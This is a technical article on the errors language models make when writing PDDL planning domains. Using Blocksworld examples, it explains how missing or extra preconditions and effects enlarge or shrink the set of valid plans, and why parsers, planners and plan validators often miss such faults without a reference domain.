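# Errors in the preconditions and effects of PDDL actions written by language models

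## Action schemas in PDDL and how language models come to write them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A program called a planner searches for the sequence, but someone must first describe when each action is possible and what it changes. The standard language for these descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and writing it has been a job for specialists. Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, count this job among the few parts of AI planning that still need manual labour. In recent years researchers have tried using large language models to turn ordinary English descriptions into PDDL.

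PDDL written by a language model often looks right because the files parse and the planner finds a plan, but an action may still lack a precondition it needs or fail to delete a fact it should. A description that allows too much tends to pass the usual checks, while one that allows too little shows up as a problem without a solution. This difference comes from the few rules that planners use to turn PDDL into a plan.

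### States, actions and plans

Classical planning, the simplest kind, assumes that the world is static, deterministic, fully observable and discrete (*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, 2026). This means that nothing happens unless the agent acts, and each action has one predictable result.

A state is a set of facts. A fact is a predicate applied to objects, such as `(on b a)` for "block b sits on block a". Facts in the set are true and all others are false, so, as Fox and Long (2003) point out in *PDDL2.1*, the description of an initial state has to list every fact that holds.

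Actions come as schemas. An action schema has typed parameters (`?x`, `?y`), preconditions and effects, and the preconditions and effects consist of literals. A literal is a predicate with its arguments, or the negation of one. A precondition is a literal that must hold before the action can go ahead. An add effect is a fact that the action makes true, and a delete effect is a fact that it makes false. Replacing the parameters with objects, a step called grounding, turns the schema into a concrete action *a* with three sets of facts: pre(*a*), add(*a*) and del(*a*). The action is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all of pre(*a*). Applying it gives the successor state

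s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action removes the facts on its delete list from the current state, then adds the facts on its add list. Because the deletes come first, a fact on both lists ends up true. A plan is a sequence of ground actions in which each action is applicable in the state produced by the previous ones, and the final state satisfies the goal. Fox and Long separate these two requirements, calling a plan executable if every step can be taken and valid if it also reaches the goal.

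PDDL goes back to a 1998 manual by the committee of a planning competition, chaired by Drew McDermott. In that manual, *PDDL* (1998), Ghallab, Howe and colleagues say that the language should express the "physics" of a domain and leave out "advice" to the planner about how to search. They also set two defaults. An action without preconditions is always executable, and a predicate that the effects do not mention keeps its old truth value. Omissions therefore have a defined meaning in PDDL. If a writer forgets a precondition, the action is allowed even where that condition is false, and if they forget a delete effect, the fact stays true after the action.

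### A correct domain: Blocksworld

A planning task in PDDL consists of two files. The domain file holds the types, predicates and action schemas. The problem file holds the objects, initial state and goal of one task, and many problem files can share a domain file. The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks on a table, one at a time. The version below has four actions. It dates from the 2000 planning competition, according to *pddl generators*, a collection of programs that produce planning problems.

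```
(define (domain blocks)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types block)
  (:predicates (holding ?x - block)
               (handempty)
               (clear ?x - block)
               (ontable ?x - block)
               (on ?x ?y - block))

  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?x - block)
    :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?x) (clear ?x))
    :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
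                 (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))

  (:action put-down
    :parameters (?x - block)
    :precondition (holding ?x)
    :effect (and (ontable ?x) (clear ?x)
                 (handempty) (not (holding ?x))))

  (:action stack
    :parameters (?x ?y - block)
    :precondition (and (clear ?y) (holding ?x))
    :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
                 (not (clear ?y)) (not (holding ?x))))

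  (:action unstack
    :parameters (?x ?y - block)
    :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
    :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y) (not (on ?x ?y))
                 (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty)))))
```

PDDL has no separate delete list; an action deletes a fact by including it as `(not ...)` in its effects. In Blocksworld, each action deletes exactly the facts it required. Picking up a block requires that the block is clear and on the table and that the hand is empty, and afterwards none of the three is true. This match is a peculiarity of Blocksworld. In a driving domain that Fox and Long give, the truck needs a road between two places, and the road is still there after the trip.

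The predicates `clear` and `handempty` are needed, even though one could work them out from the other facts, because the plainest fragment of PDDL, named STRIPS after an early planner, cannot test for the absence of a fact. Bacchus (2000), in *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition*, records the removal of negative preconditions from STRIPS actions. "Nothing is on y" therefore needs a positive fact of its own, and every action has to keep that fact up to date. Ten of the eighteen effects in the four schemas only update `clear` or `handempty`. A writer thinking about what the hand does, and not about which facts have to stay consistent, can easily leave one of these effects out.

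A small task with three blocks shows the rule at work. Teaching material from UMBC, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, contains it under slightly different predicate names (`arm-empty` for `handempty`, for instance). Translated into the names used above, it reads:

```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects a b c - block)
  (:init (ontable a) (on b a) (on c b) (clear c) (handempty))
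  (:goal (and (on a b) (on b c))))
```

The tower has c on top and a at the bottom, and the goal reverses it. Six steps do it:

| Step | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | (ontable a) (on b a) (on c b) (clear c) (handempty) |
| (unstack c b) | (ontable a) (on b a) (clear b) (holding c) |
| (put-down c) | (ontable a) (ontable c) (on b a) (clear b) (clear c) (handempty) |
| (unstack b a) | (ontable a) (ontable c) (clear a) (clear c) (holding b) |
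| (stack b c) | (ontable a) (ontable c) (on b c) (clear a) (clear b) (handempty) |
| (pick-up a) | (ontable c) (on b c) (clear b) (holding a) |
| (stack a b) | (ontable c) (on b c) (on a b) (clear a) (handempty) |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

Three blocks give 19 possible facts and so 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible states. From the start above, the planner can reach only 22 of them, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with a block in it. The rest are nonsense, such as a block that is on the table and in the hand at once. The planner cannot reach them because of the sensible initial state and the exact wording of the four schemas; no line of the domain file declares them impossible. For example, grounding produces `(stack a a)`, which would put a block on itself. This action never becomes applicable, but only because `pick-up` and `unstack`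 delete `clear` for the block they lift.

### What the tools do

A parser turns a PDDL file into a data structure, or stops with an error message at an unbalanced parenthesis or unknown keyword. Many parsers and syntax checkers also verify that the file is consistent with itself. The 1998 manual requires each use of a predicate to match its declaration in the number of arguments and, where the domain has types, in their types. Fox and Long mention tools that also compare the features used in a file with the `:requirements` line at its top. These checks do not test whether the actions describe the world correctly, such as whether a hand can lift a block with another block on it.

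A planner takes a domain file and a problem file and looks for a plan. The simplest planners start from the initial state, compute the state that each applicable ground action leads to, and repeat this from the new states until one satisfies the goal or no new states remain. Practical planners such as Fast Downward also estimate each state's distance to the goal so that they can try promising states first. Others, such as K\*, return multiple plans for one problem. All of them use only the two files, so a sound planner's plan is valid in the domain as written, even if the domain isn't what its writer intended.

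A plan validator checks a finished plan rather than searching for one. It takes a domain file, a problem file and the plan, and steps through the plan with the successor rule, as in the table above. It reports an error if a precondition fails along the way or the goal does not hold at the end. Most studies use VAL, which also contains a syntax checker for domain files, so "VAL found no error" can mean either that a plan is valid or that a domain file passed the syntax check. Researchers can also take a plan that a planner found in a model's domain and validate it against a domain that people wrote.

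### Two ways of asking a model for a domain

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, ask a language model for one action at a time. Their prompt contains instructions, one or two worked examples from another domain (Blocksworld, in their experiments), a description of the setting and the agent's physical limits, a description of the action wanted, and a list of the predicates created so far. The model returns the action's parameters, preconditions and effects, along with any new predicates it needed, each explained in English. The list starts empty, so the model invents every predicate, and the list grows from action to action. After the last action, the researchers run the whole series again with the full list in the prompt, because the model may have missed conditions for which the list had no predicate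 yet. For example, it may not account for furniture being shut until the action for opening furniture has added a predicate for that.

Oswald and colleagues also have the model write one action at a time, but they take the predicates from an existing domain. They replace one of the original schemas with the model's version and leave the other actions unchanged. Blocksworld yields up to four test domains this way, each with one model-written action. This isolates the fault in a single action, but the model does not have to invent a consistent vocabulary. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues (2026) try a third arrangement in *ALPSBench*, where the model sees all the actions it has written so far and may revise them.

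The alternative is to request the whole domain at once. Guan and colleagues acknowledged that this might give the model a better overall view of the actions. They decided against it because a long prompt could exceed the model's context window, because their corrections continue the same dialogue and need room there, and because the stepwise procedure already worked well enough. The first two reasons concern prompt length rather than schema quality, and later projects did request whole domains. Tantakoun and colleagues include a single-pass condition in their benchmark, which they say was inspired by *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark with hundreds of domains. *PDDLCoder* (2026) has the model generate the domain and problem files together from descriptions that omit predicate signatures, parameters, preconditions and effects.

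Whichever procedure researchers choose, the result depends a good deal on how much detail the English description includes. Oswald and colleagues compare three kinds of description. Their "base" description of `unstack` has only the name, the parameters and a one-line explanation that a hand takes block x off block y. The "flipped" description adds the preconditions that the action also deletes, which for `unstack` are that x is clear, that x is on y and that the hand is empty. Every Blocksworld action deletes all its preconditions, so in that domain the flipped description includes them all. The "random" description adds the same number of literals, drawn from both preconditions and effects. Tantakoun and colleagues also use a "skeleton" description, which is less detailed than the base one and has only the name and parameters.

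A precondition can thus be missing because the model misread a condition that the text stated, or because it failed to think of one that the text left out. Guan and colleagues make the same distinction. They rely on the model to translate when the description is full, and on its general knowledge of the world when the description is bare ("this action enables the robot to use a microwave to heat food").

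### Wrong against what?

Whether a schema is wrong depends on what somebody meant it to describe. The household robot in the experiments of Guan and colleagues has a single gripper, and they do not want it to open a fridge while holding a mug. Its action for opening the fridge therefore needs the precondition that the gripper is empty. For a robot with two arms, the same precondition might be a mistake.

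When the intention exists only in people's heads, people have to judge whether the model's domain matches it. To automate this judgement, Oswald and colleagues have the model reconstruct a vetted domain, which they call the ground truth. Such a reference domain, written or checked by people and treated as correct for a study, represents the intention only as well as it was vetted. Tantakoun and colleagues complain that many domains collected from the web came without problem files, so it is doubtful whether anyone had ever used them to find a plan.

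An action can differ from the one in a reference domain and still be correct. For example, adding `(not (ontable ?x))` to the effects of `stack` above would change nothing, because a block in the hand is never on the table. Oswald and colleagues note that a schema can also list a fact as an effect without consequence if it already requires that fact and no action ever changes it. Two whole domains can both be correct even when hardly a line of one matches the other. *pddl generators* also describes a Blocksworld with three actions and no robot hand, in which blocks move directly from table to block, block to table or block to block. The task with three blocks takes three steps in that version instead of six.

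A written domain should allow the same plans as the intended domain, and it can fail to do so in two ways. It is too permissive if it accepts plans that the intended domain forbids, and too restrictive if it rejects plans that the intended domain allows. It can be both at once, when one action lacks a precondition and another has an extra one. A problem is solvable in the written domain if the planner finds a plan there, but that plan is correct only if it is also valid in the reference domain. *PDDLCoder* counts a success when the plan runs in the reference environment and reaches the goal, and explicitly does not claim that the two domains are equivalent.

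The literature has no settled name for a schema that parses but misdescribes its action. Tantakoun and colleagues call this a semantic error. Oswald and colleagues use the same term for PDDL that is grammatical but does not fit the intended problems, because a type is unexpected, a predicate has the wrong number of arguments or the action has the wrong name. They class a schema with a forgotten precondition as a "different domain" instead, and only if the plans they try reveal the difference. "Error of meaning" is a plainer term for this kind of mistake.

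## How a missing or extra condition changes the set of valid plans

The type of error in a single literal usually determines whether the set of valid plans can grow or shrink. If a schema lacks a precondition or a delete effect, every intended plan stays valid and new plans may become valid too. If it has an extra precondition, a missing add effect or an extra delete effect, no new plans become valid and some intended ones may become invalid. Both claims follow from the successor rule, but the claims about effects assume that preconditions and goals contain no negation. In domains that use negation, a missing delete effect can invalidate intended plans.

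Each comparison below is between an intended domain and a written domain with the same predicates, action names and problem file. The intended domain is the four-action Blocksworld given earlier, and one small problem serves for almost all the examples. Block c sits on a, while a and b are on the table:

```
(:init (ontable a) (ontable b) (on c a)
       (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
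```

As with the earlier tower, the shortest plan in the correct domain has six actions.

| Step | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | (ontable a) (ontable b) (on c a) (clear b) (clear c) (handempty) |
| (unstack c a) | (ontable a) (ontable b) (clear a) (clear b) (holding c) |
| (put-down c) | (ontable a) (ontable b) (ontable c) (clear a) (clear b) (clear c) (handempty) |
| (pick-up b) | (ontable a) (ontable c) (clear a) (clear c) (holding b) |
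| (stack b c) | (ontable a) (ontable c) (on b c) (clear a) (clear b) (handempty) |
| (pick-up a) | (ontable c) (on b c) (clear b) (holding a) |
| (stack a b) | (ontable c) (on b c) (on a b) (clear a) (handempty) |

No other sequence of six actions reaches the goal.

### A missing precondition

If the written version of an action lacks one precondition but has the right effects, every plan that is valid in the intended domain is also valid in the written domain. The plan starts from the same state in both domains. At each step, the current state satisfies all the intended preconditions, so it also satisfies the written ones, which are a subset of them. Because the effects are identical, the step leads to the same next state in both domains. The plan therefore ends in the same state in both, and that state satisfies the goal.

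The reverse does not hold. A new plan can appear as soon as the planner can reach a state where the remaining preconditions hold and the forgotten one does not. If `pick-up` lacks `(clear ?x)`, the hand can pull a block out from under another, and four actions solve the problem:

| Step | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | (ontable a) (ontable b) (on c a) (clear b) (clear c) (handempty) |
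| (pick-up b) | (ontable a) (on c a) (clear c) (holding b) |
| (stack b c) | (ontable a) (on c a) (on b c) (clear b) (handempty) |
| (pick-up a) | (on c a) (on b c) (clear b) (holding a) |
| (stack a b) | (on c a) (on b c) (on a b) (clear a) (handempty) |

In the final state, c is on a, a is on b and b is on c. The blocks form a ring, none of them touches the table, and a counts as clear although c is on top of it. The planner accepts this plan because the final state contains both goal facts and each step meets the preconditions as written.

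The correct six-step plan is still valid in this domain, but a planner that guarantees a shortest plan will never return it. There are only two four-step plans (the other one moves a before b), and both are wrong. A permissive fault can shorten the shortest plan but never lengthen it, so a planner that is better at finding short plans will more reliably return one that depends on the fault.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) defines a domain as a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A domain is complete with respect to another if it contains all of the other's transitions, and sound if it contains no transition that the other lacks. A complete domain therefore allows every plan that is valid in the other, and a sound domain allows only plans that are valid in the other. If a domain's only error is a missing precondition,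 it is complete with respect to the correct domain.

### A missing delete effect

A forgotten delete effect needs a different argument because it changes the next state. If the fact was true before the action, the intended action removes it and the written action keeps it, so neither domain's set of transitions contains the other's. But if preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, every plan that is valid in the intended domain is also valid in the written one.

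As before, we run an intended plan in both domains. It reaches state *sᵢ* after *i* steps in the intended domain and state *tᵢ* after the same steps in the written domain. The claim is that *sᵢ* ⊆ *tᵢ* at every step, meaning that the written domain's state contains every fact in the intended domain's state and perhaps some stale ones.

1. At the start the two states are equal.
2. If *sᵢ* ⊆ *tᵢ*, the next action is applicable in both, since pre(*a*) ⊆ *sᵢ* ⊆ *tᵢ*.
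3. The written action removes no fact that the intended action keeps, and it adds the same facts. So *sᵢ₊₁* ⊆ *tᵢ₊₁*.
4. The goal facts are in the last intended state and therefore also in the last written state.

Planners often use this result. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (Hoffmann, 2011) describes a planner that deliberately removes every delete effect from a task, solves the simplified task, and uses the length of the solution to estimate the distance to the goal. This simplification is called delete relaxation, and a plan for the simplified task is called a relaxed plan. Hoffmann's first proposition includes the inclusion above for the case where all delete effects are removed, which means that any plan for the original task is also a relaxed plan. If there is no relaxed plan, the original task has no plan either. A program can decide in polynomial time whether a relaxed plan exists,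 although finding the shortest one is intractable.

For the three blocks, the shortest relaxed plan has five actions: `(unstack c a)`, `(pick-up b)`, `(stack b c)`, `(pick-up a)` and `(stack a b)`. It skips putting c down, because c stays clear and the hand stays empty after c is lifted. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) describes a similar shortcut in Blocksworld, where block C need not go to the table because B's surface is still marked as free after C is stacked onto it. In another of its examples, vehicles always take the shortest connection on the map because driving no longer uses fuel.

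A model that forgets one delete effect has carried out a small part of this relaxation by accident. Suppose `pick-up` lacks `(not (handempty))`. The hand then still counts as empty after it has picked up a block from the table, and it can take another:

| Step | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | (ontable a) (ontable b) (on c a) (clear b) (clear c) (handempty) |
| (pick-up b) | (ontable a) (on c a) (clear c) (holding b) (handempty) |
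| (unstack c a) | (ontable a) (clear a) (holding b) (holding c) |
| (put-down c) | (ontable a) (ontable c) (clear a) (clear c) (holding b) (handempty) |
| (stack b c) | (ontable a) (ontable c) (on b c) (clear a) (clear b) (handempty) |
| (pick-up a) | (ontable c) (on b c) (clear b) (holding a) (handempty) |
| (stack a b) | (ontable c) (on b c) (on a b) (clear a) (handempty) |

This plan uses the same six actions as the correct one and ends in the same state, but the actions are in a different order, so at one point the hand holds both b and c. Five six-step plans now reach the goal, and in four of them the hand holds two blocks at once. A planner might return the correct one, in which case the fault can't be detected from the plan.

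Some missing delete effects are harmless. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* calls a delete effect relevant if the deleted fact is a precondition of another action or part of the goal. If nothing requires the fact, leaving it true cannot make any new step possible.

### Extra preconditions, missing add effects and extra delete effects

Each restrictive fault is a permissive fault with the two domains exchanged, so the earlier arguments still apply. If the written action has an extra precondition, the intended action is the written one without it. By the argument about missing preconditions, every valid plan in the written domain is then valid in the intended domain. Exchanging the domains gives the same result for an extra delete effect. If an add effect is missing, the written state is always a subset of the intended one, so every valid plan in the written domain is again valid in the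 intended domain. The arguments about effects again assume that no precondition or goal contains a negation.

Any plan that a planner finds in such a domain is therefore correct, but it may find none. Suppose `unstack` fails to add `(clear ?y)`, so that the block underneath does not become clear when the hand lifts the one on top:

| Step | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | (ontable a) (ontable b) (on c a) (clear b) (clear c) (handempty) |
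| (unstack c a) | (ontable a) (ontable b) (clear b) (holding c) |
| (put-down c) | (ontable a) (ontable b) (ontable c) (clear b) (clear c) (handempty) |

Nothing is on a any more, but `(clear a)` is missing from the state, and no sequence of actions can add it. Only `(put-down a)` and the actions that stack a on something add it, but they require the hand to hold a, and the hand can grasp a only if a is clear. A planner that searches all reachable states finds only 14, compared with 22 in the correct domain.

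The delete relaxation can prove the same thing without searching through states. Hoffmann's algorithm starts with the six facts of the initial state and repeatedly adds every fact that some applicable action could add, never removing any. The first round adds `(holding b)` and `(holding c)`. The second adds `(ontable c)` and four facts that put b or c on b or c, two of them nonsensical, such as `(on b b)`. The third adds nothing, so the algorithm stops with 13 of the 19 possible facts. `(on a b)` is not one of them, so neither a relaxed plan nor a real plan exists. Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024) use this kind of result in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*. When a goal is unreachable, they take their first clues from the unreachable actions and predicates that Fast Downward identifies while translating the PDDL files.

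An over-constrained action can leave some problems solvable. Suppose `stack` also requires `(ontable ?y)`, so the hand can build only on a block that rests on the table. The problem above then has no solution, because a has to go on b after b has left the table. If the goal is just `(on a b)`, four actions still suffice, and the plan is correct. Likewise, an extra effect `(not (ontable ?y))` in `stack` leaves the six-step plan valid. It causes trouble only in a later task that requires taking the tower apart and picking up the bottom block, which no longer counts as being on the table. Testing therefore reveals a restrictive fault only if at least one test problem needs the forbidden move.

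At the extreme, a domain in which no action is ever applicable has no wrong plans. Aineto and Scala give the example of a model in which every action requires every literal, both positive and negative, which no state can satisfy. Such a model is trivially sound, so they rank sound models by how many transitions they retain.

Extra and missing preconditions take different evidence to correct. Aineto and Scala study programs that learn action schemas from examples of actions succeeding or failing. When an action succeeds, any condition that was false beforehand can't be a precondition, so successes gradually remove extra preconditions. Only a failed attempt can rule out an empty list of preconditions, because any number of successes is consistent with an action that has none. Plans that work contain no failures, so Aineto and Scala produced failures by trying random actions in the states along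 the plans. For their version of Blocksworld, they collected 66 successful steps and 882 failed attempts.

Extra preconditions become unlikely to survive as successful runs accumulate. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) bounds their chance of survival for a learner that drops a precondition only when a run contradicts it. If a given set of preconditions wrongly forbids a step in at least a fraction ε/2 of runs, the probability that the learner still holds that set after *m* runs is at most (1 − ε/2)^*m*. With ε = 0.1 and 100 runs, this is about 0.6 per cent. There is no corresponding bound for a precondition that the learner never had.

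### When a forgotten delete effect blocks a plan

The argument about delete effects assumed that a larger state is at least as good as a smaller one. Hoffmann explains that this holds in STRIPS because the preconditions and the goal are all positive. He faces the same limitation when he extends the relaxation to numbers. If a variable starts at 0 and the goal is to get it below 0, ignoring every decrease makes the task unsolvable rather than easier.

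With negative preconditions, a stale fact can also make a problem unsolvable in an ordinary domain. In a Blocksworld that replaces `(handempty)` with its opposite, `(handfull)`, lifting a block requires `(not (handfull))` and adds `(handfull)`, while `put-down` and `stack` delete it. If `put-down` lacks that delete effect, the hand still counts as full after putting a block on the table and can never lift another. In the problem above, c has to end up on the table with the other two blocks still to be moved, so no plan exists. A stale fact can also make a negative goal unreachable. If the goal also contains `(not (on c a))` and `unstack` does not delete `(on ?x ?y)`, the problem has no solution, whether the domain uses `(handempty)` or `(handfull)`.

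The opposite reversal also occurs. In the `(handfull)` version, a `pick-up` that doesn't add `(handfull)` lets the hand take a second block. The oversight and its consequence are the same as with the missing `(not (handempty))` above, but the omitted effect is an add effect. Whether the fault is permissive therefore depends on how the other schemas use the fact.

Some planners remove negative preconditions by giving every fact a twin that is true exactly when the fact is false. Deleting `(handfull)` then means removing it and adding its twin. An action that omits this deletion therefore lacks both a delete effect and an add effect. The missing delete effect can allow extra plans, and the missing add effect can rule plans out.

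Conditional effects, which happen only if some condition holds, can also break the argument, even when all conditions are positive. Suppose an action puts out every wet match. If an earlier drying action is missing the delete effect for `(wet m)`, match m goes out in the written domain but stays lit in the intended one, so a plan whose goal requires m to be lit fails only in the written domain. The argument about missing preconditions still holds despite both complications, because the two runs pass through identical states whatever the conditions are.

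These exceptions matter for the domains that researchers now give to language models. In the benchmark by Tantakoun and colleagues, even the easy domains use negative preconditions, and the hard ones add conditional effects. In such domains, whether a missing delete effect is permissive depends on where the undeleted fact occurs.

### Replaced and swapped literals

Replacing the right literal with a wrong one combines two errors, a missing literal and an extra one. One error may allow new plans while the other rules out correct ones. In that case, neither the set of plans valid under the faulty action nor the set valid under the correct action necessarily contains the other.

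Suppose `stack` adds `(on ?y ?x)` instead of `(on ?x ?y)`. The correct six-step plan can still run from beginning to end, but the final state contains `(on c b)` and `(on b a)`, so the goal does not hold and the written domain rejects the plan. The planner finds another one with six actions:

`(unstack c a)`, `(put-down c)`, `(pick-up b)`, `(stack b a)`, `(pick-up c)`, `(stack c b)`

In the written domain, this plan ends with `(ontable a)`, `(on a b)`, `(on b c)`, `(clear c)` and `(handempty)`, which satisfies the goal. The problem is solvable and the plan has the expected length, but a real hand that followed it would build the tower upside down, with c at the top and a at the bottom.

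Other swaps only remove valid plans. If `stack` requires `(clear ?x)` instead of `(clear ?y)`, the held block must be clear, which is never true while the hand holds it, so `stack` can never be applied. Dropping `(clear ?y)` alone would have let the planner put a block on an occupied one, but the added condition rules out those plans too. Spelling one predicate two ways or giving a parameter the wrong type can also block an action that would otherwise be possible.

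### Contradictory effects

An action contradicts itself if its effects include both a fact and its negation. Under the successor rule, which applies deletes before adds, the fact ends up true. PDDL 2.1 defines state changes in this order, but if two actions happen at the same moment and one adds a fact that the other deletes, the result is undefined. Hoffmann, and Tantakoun and colleagues, give the rule for a single action in the same order, which a planning course at the University of Basel calls add-after-delete semantics.

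Applying delete effects before add effects is also useful in correct domains. A typical driving action deletes the fact that the truck is at its starting place and adds the fact that it is at its destination. If the planner uses the same place for both parameters, the action deletes and adds the same fact. Because the add is applied last, the truck stays where it is. In the opposite order, the truck would end up with no location.

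Under this rule, an extra add effect in a faulty schema can cancel a correct delete effect, but an extra delete effect cannot cancel a correct add effect. If `pick-up` contains both `(not (handempty))` and `(handempty)`, it behaves like the version without the delete effect, and the hand can hold two blocks. If `put-down` contains both `(clear ?x)` and `(not (clear ?x))`, the extra delete effect does not change the action's behavior. With positive preconditions and goals, contradictory effects can therefore make a domain too permissive but never too restrictive. Contradictory preconditions can make it too restrictive, because an action that requires a fact to be both true and false is never applicable.

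Planning tools do not always correctly handle actions that can add and delete the same fact. In 2010 a developer of the planner Fast Downward reported that its translator, which converts PDDL into the planner's internal form, stopped with an internal error on an action with conditional effects. Depending on where the other objects stood, the action could add or delete the fact that a block was at a certain table. The developer described this as a limitation of the planner, not an error in the input, because under PDDL's rules "the add effect then wins". In 2013 a colleague changed the translator so that a conditional delete effect takes place only if no add effect for the same fact does. Translation took 0.018 seconds longer on average across all their test tasks. Because the additional conditions can make an action much larger, the developers also discussed processing the effects in order,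 with add effects last.

Not every formalism shares this convention. Some definitions of STRIPS exclude contradictory effects by assuming that the add and delete lists have no fact in common. Aineto and Scala describe a state with both positive and negative literals, and they allow no state in which a fact is both true and false. Taken literally, their definition gives an action with contradictory effects no next state, so the action could never be applied. The same schema would be too restrictive under their definition but too permissive under the rule that planners follow.

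The table below shows whether each fault enlarges or shrinks the set of valid plans when preconditions and goals are positive and effects are unconditional. It also lists the cases where the result differs.

| Fault | Direction | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Too permissive | No change if the condition holds anyway whenever the others do |
| Extra precondition | Too restrictive | No change if the condition holds anyway whenever the others do |
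| Missing delete effect | Too permissive | Can block an action or goal that needs the fact to be false; no change if nothing needs the fact |
| Extra add effect | Too permissive | Can block an action or goal that needs the fact to be false |
| Missing add effect | Too restrictive | Can allow an action that needs the fact to be false |
| Extra delete effect | Too restrictive | Can allow an action that needs the fact to be false; no change if the action also adds the fact |
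| Fact both added and deleted | Too permissive if the delete effect was the correct one, otherwise no change | Some formal definitions exclude the action altogether |
| Replaced or swapped literal | Either direction, or both at once | One half of the mistake can hide the other |

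## What parsers, planners and plan validators can and cannot detect

A domain written by a language model usually passes through a parser, a planner and a plan validator. None of them compares it with the intended domain unless someone supplies a reference domain, so all three usually finish normally when a fault is permissive. A restrictive fault may prevent the planner from finding a plan.

Parsers, planners and plan validators can all accept a domain even when its actions have no preconditions. Suppose we delete every precondition from the four Blocksworld schemas and rerun the earlier problem, in which c starts on a and the goal is to have a on b and b on c. The file parses, because PDDL allows actions without preconditions. The planner finds a two-action plan, `(stack a b)` and `(stack b c)`, in which the hand never picks anything up. The validator steps through both actions, finds the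 goal satisfied and accepts the plan.

### What the parser compares

A parser checks a file only against the grammar and the file's own declarations. It could report an error if `put-down` required `(holding ?x ?y)`, because the file declares `holding` with one argument. If `pick-up` lacks `(clear ?x)`, the parser has no error to report, because the remaining preconditions are well formed and no declaration in a PDDL file lists the preconditions an action ought to have.

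When the parser finds an error, its message is usually specific. Guan and colleagues wrote scripts that look for unsupported keywords, types that the prompt did not mention, and new predicates with the same name as an existing predicate or type. One sample message gives the invalid type, `pump`, and the parameter that has it. They leave rarer errors to VAL, which can report that the second parameter of `object-on` should be a piece of furniture, not a household object. A person or a model can act on such a message without knowing anything about the task.

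Type checks also catch some errors of meaning, but only when the error causes a type mismatch. If a driving action contains `(at ?place ?truck)` instead of `(at ?truck ?place)`, the arguments have the wrong types and the parser can report an error. In Blocksworld, type checks miss `(on ?y ?x)` written in place of `(on ?x ?y)` because both arguments are blocks.

### Validating a plan in the domain that produced it

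A sound planner returns only plans that are valid for the domain and problem files it receives. A validator given the same two files will therefore always accept the plan, even if the domain has no preconditions at all. This test can show that the planner works, but it provides no information about the domain.

VAL's developers built it to test planners. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe its use in the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans from the competitors' programs. Competitors all work from the same domain files, and the check is meant to show whether their planners handle those files correctly. They add that even a planner with a soundness proof needs this check, because the proof depends on how its authors formulated the meaning of PDDL. When a language model writes the domain, the planner is trusted and the domain is in doubt,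 but the check still tests the planner rather than the domain.

Validating a plan against a model-written domain is informative when the plan does not come from a planner using that same domain. In one experiment, Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 propose plans and used VAL to check them against a domain that GPT-4 had also written. GPT-4 often overlooked preconditions when it planned, and VAL found these errors. But VAL could detect violations only of preconditions in the domain file, so if one had been missing, it would have accepted plans that violated it. The researchers avoided this by having experts correct the domain first.

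A validator needs a reference domain to detect a missing precondition. In the four-action plan that pulls block a out from under block c, VAL would accept the first two steps under the correct Blocksworld schemas and stop at `(pick-up a)`, because `(clear a)` is false. This check works only if the generated and reference files use the same action names, parameter order and object names. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) therefore gave models the names and parameters of the actions but had them write everything else, including the problem file. It counted how many results were solvable and, using VAL with the reference files, how many were correct.

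For 100 Blocksworld problems described in natural-sounding English, GPT-4o mini produced solvable PDDL for 19, but only 3 were correct. GPT-4o produced 64 solvable and 60 correct, and o3-mini 79 and 68. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, produced 61 solvable and 10 correct when the description listed every precondition and effect. These models are old, but the gap between solvable and correct results shows why plans need to be checked against reference files. Given only the models' own files, VAL would have accepted all 19 plans from GPT-4o mini, including the 16 wrong ones.

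Correctness in this sense still covers only one plan per problem. If that plan doesn't use the fault, VAL accepts it and the fault goes undetected. A rejected plan doesn't prove that an action is wrong either, since the model may have misstated the initial state or the goal. Huang and Zhang had to read samples of the output to tell these cases apart. In the open models' output, the error they found most often was swapped parameters in the preconditions of `stack`, which led to incorrect plans.

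Benchmarks have reference domains because researchers choose tasks that somebody has already formalised. Someone who asks a language model for a new domain usually has no reference domain, so they can run the parser, the planner and the validator only on the model's files.

### What "no plan" leaves open

A restrictive fault can remove every valid plan for a problem, and a planner can detect that. But the planner's result depends on both the domain file and the problem file. If the problem file omits `(handempty)` from the initial state, no action in the correct Blocksworld domain is applicable, because lifting a block requires an empty hand and the other two actions require a held block. The planner finds no plan, just as when `unstack` fails to add `(clear ?y)`. It also finds no plan if the goal contains both `(on a b)` and `(on b a)`.

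Errors in problem files often cause planning to fail. After experts had corrected the domains in Guan and colleagues' study, Fast Downward failed on only a few household tasks, each time because GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), models wrote both the domain and problem files while exploring simulated houses. The researchers inspected 27 errors still unresolved at the end of failed runs and traced most planner failures to goals that were empty, repeated or impossible. In one kind of case, the goal was still to find an object the robot already held.

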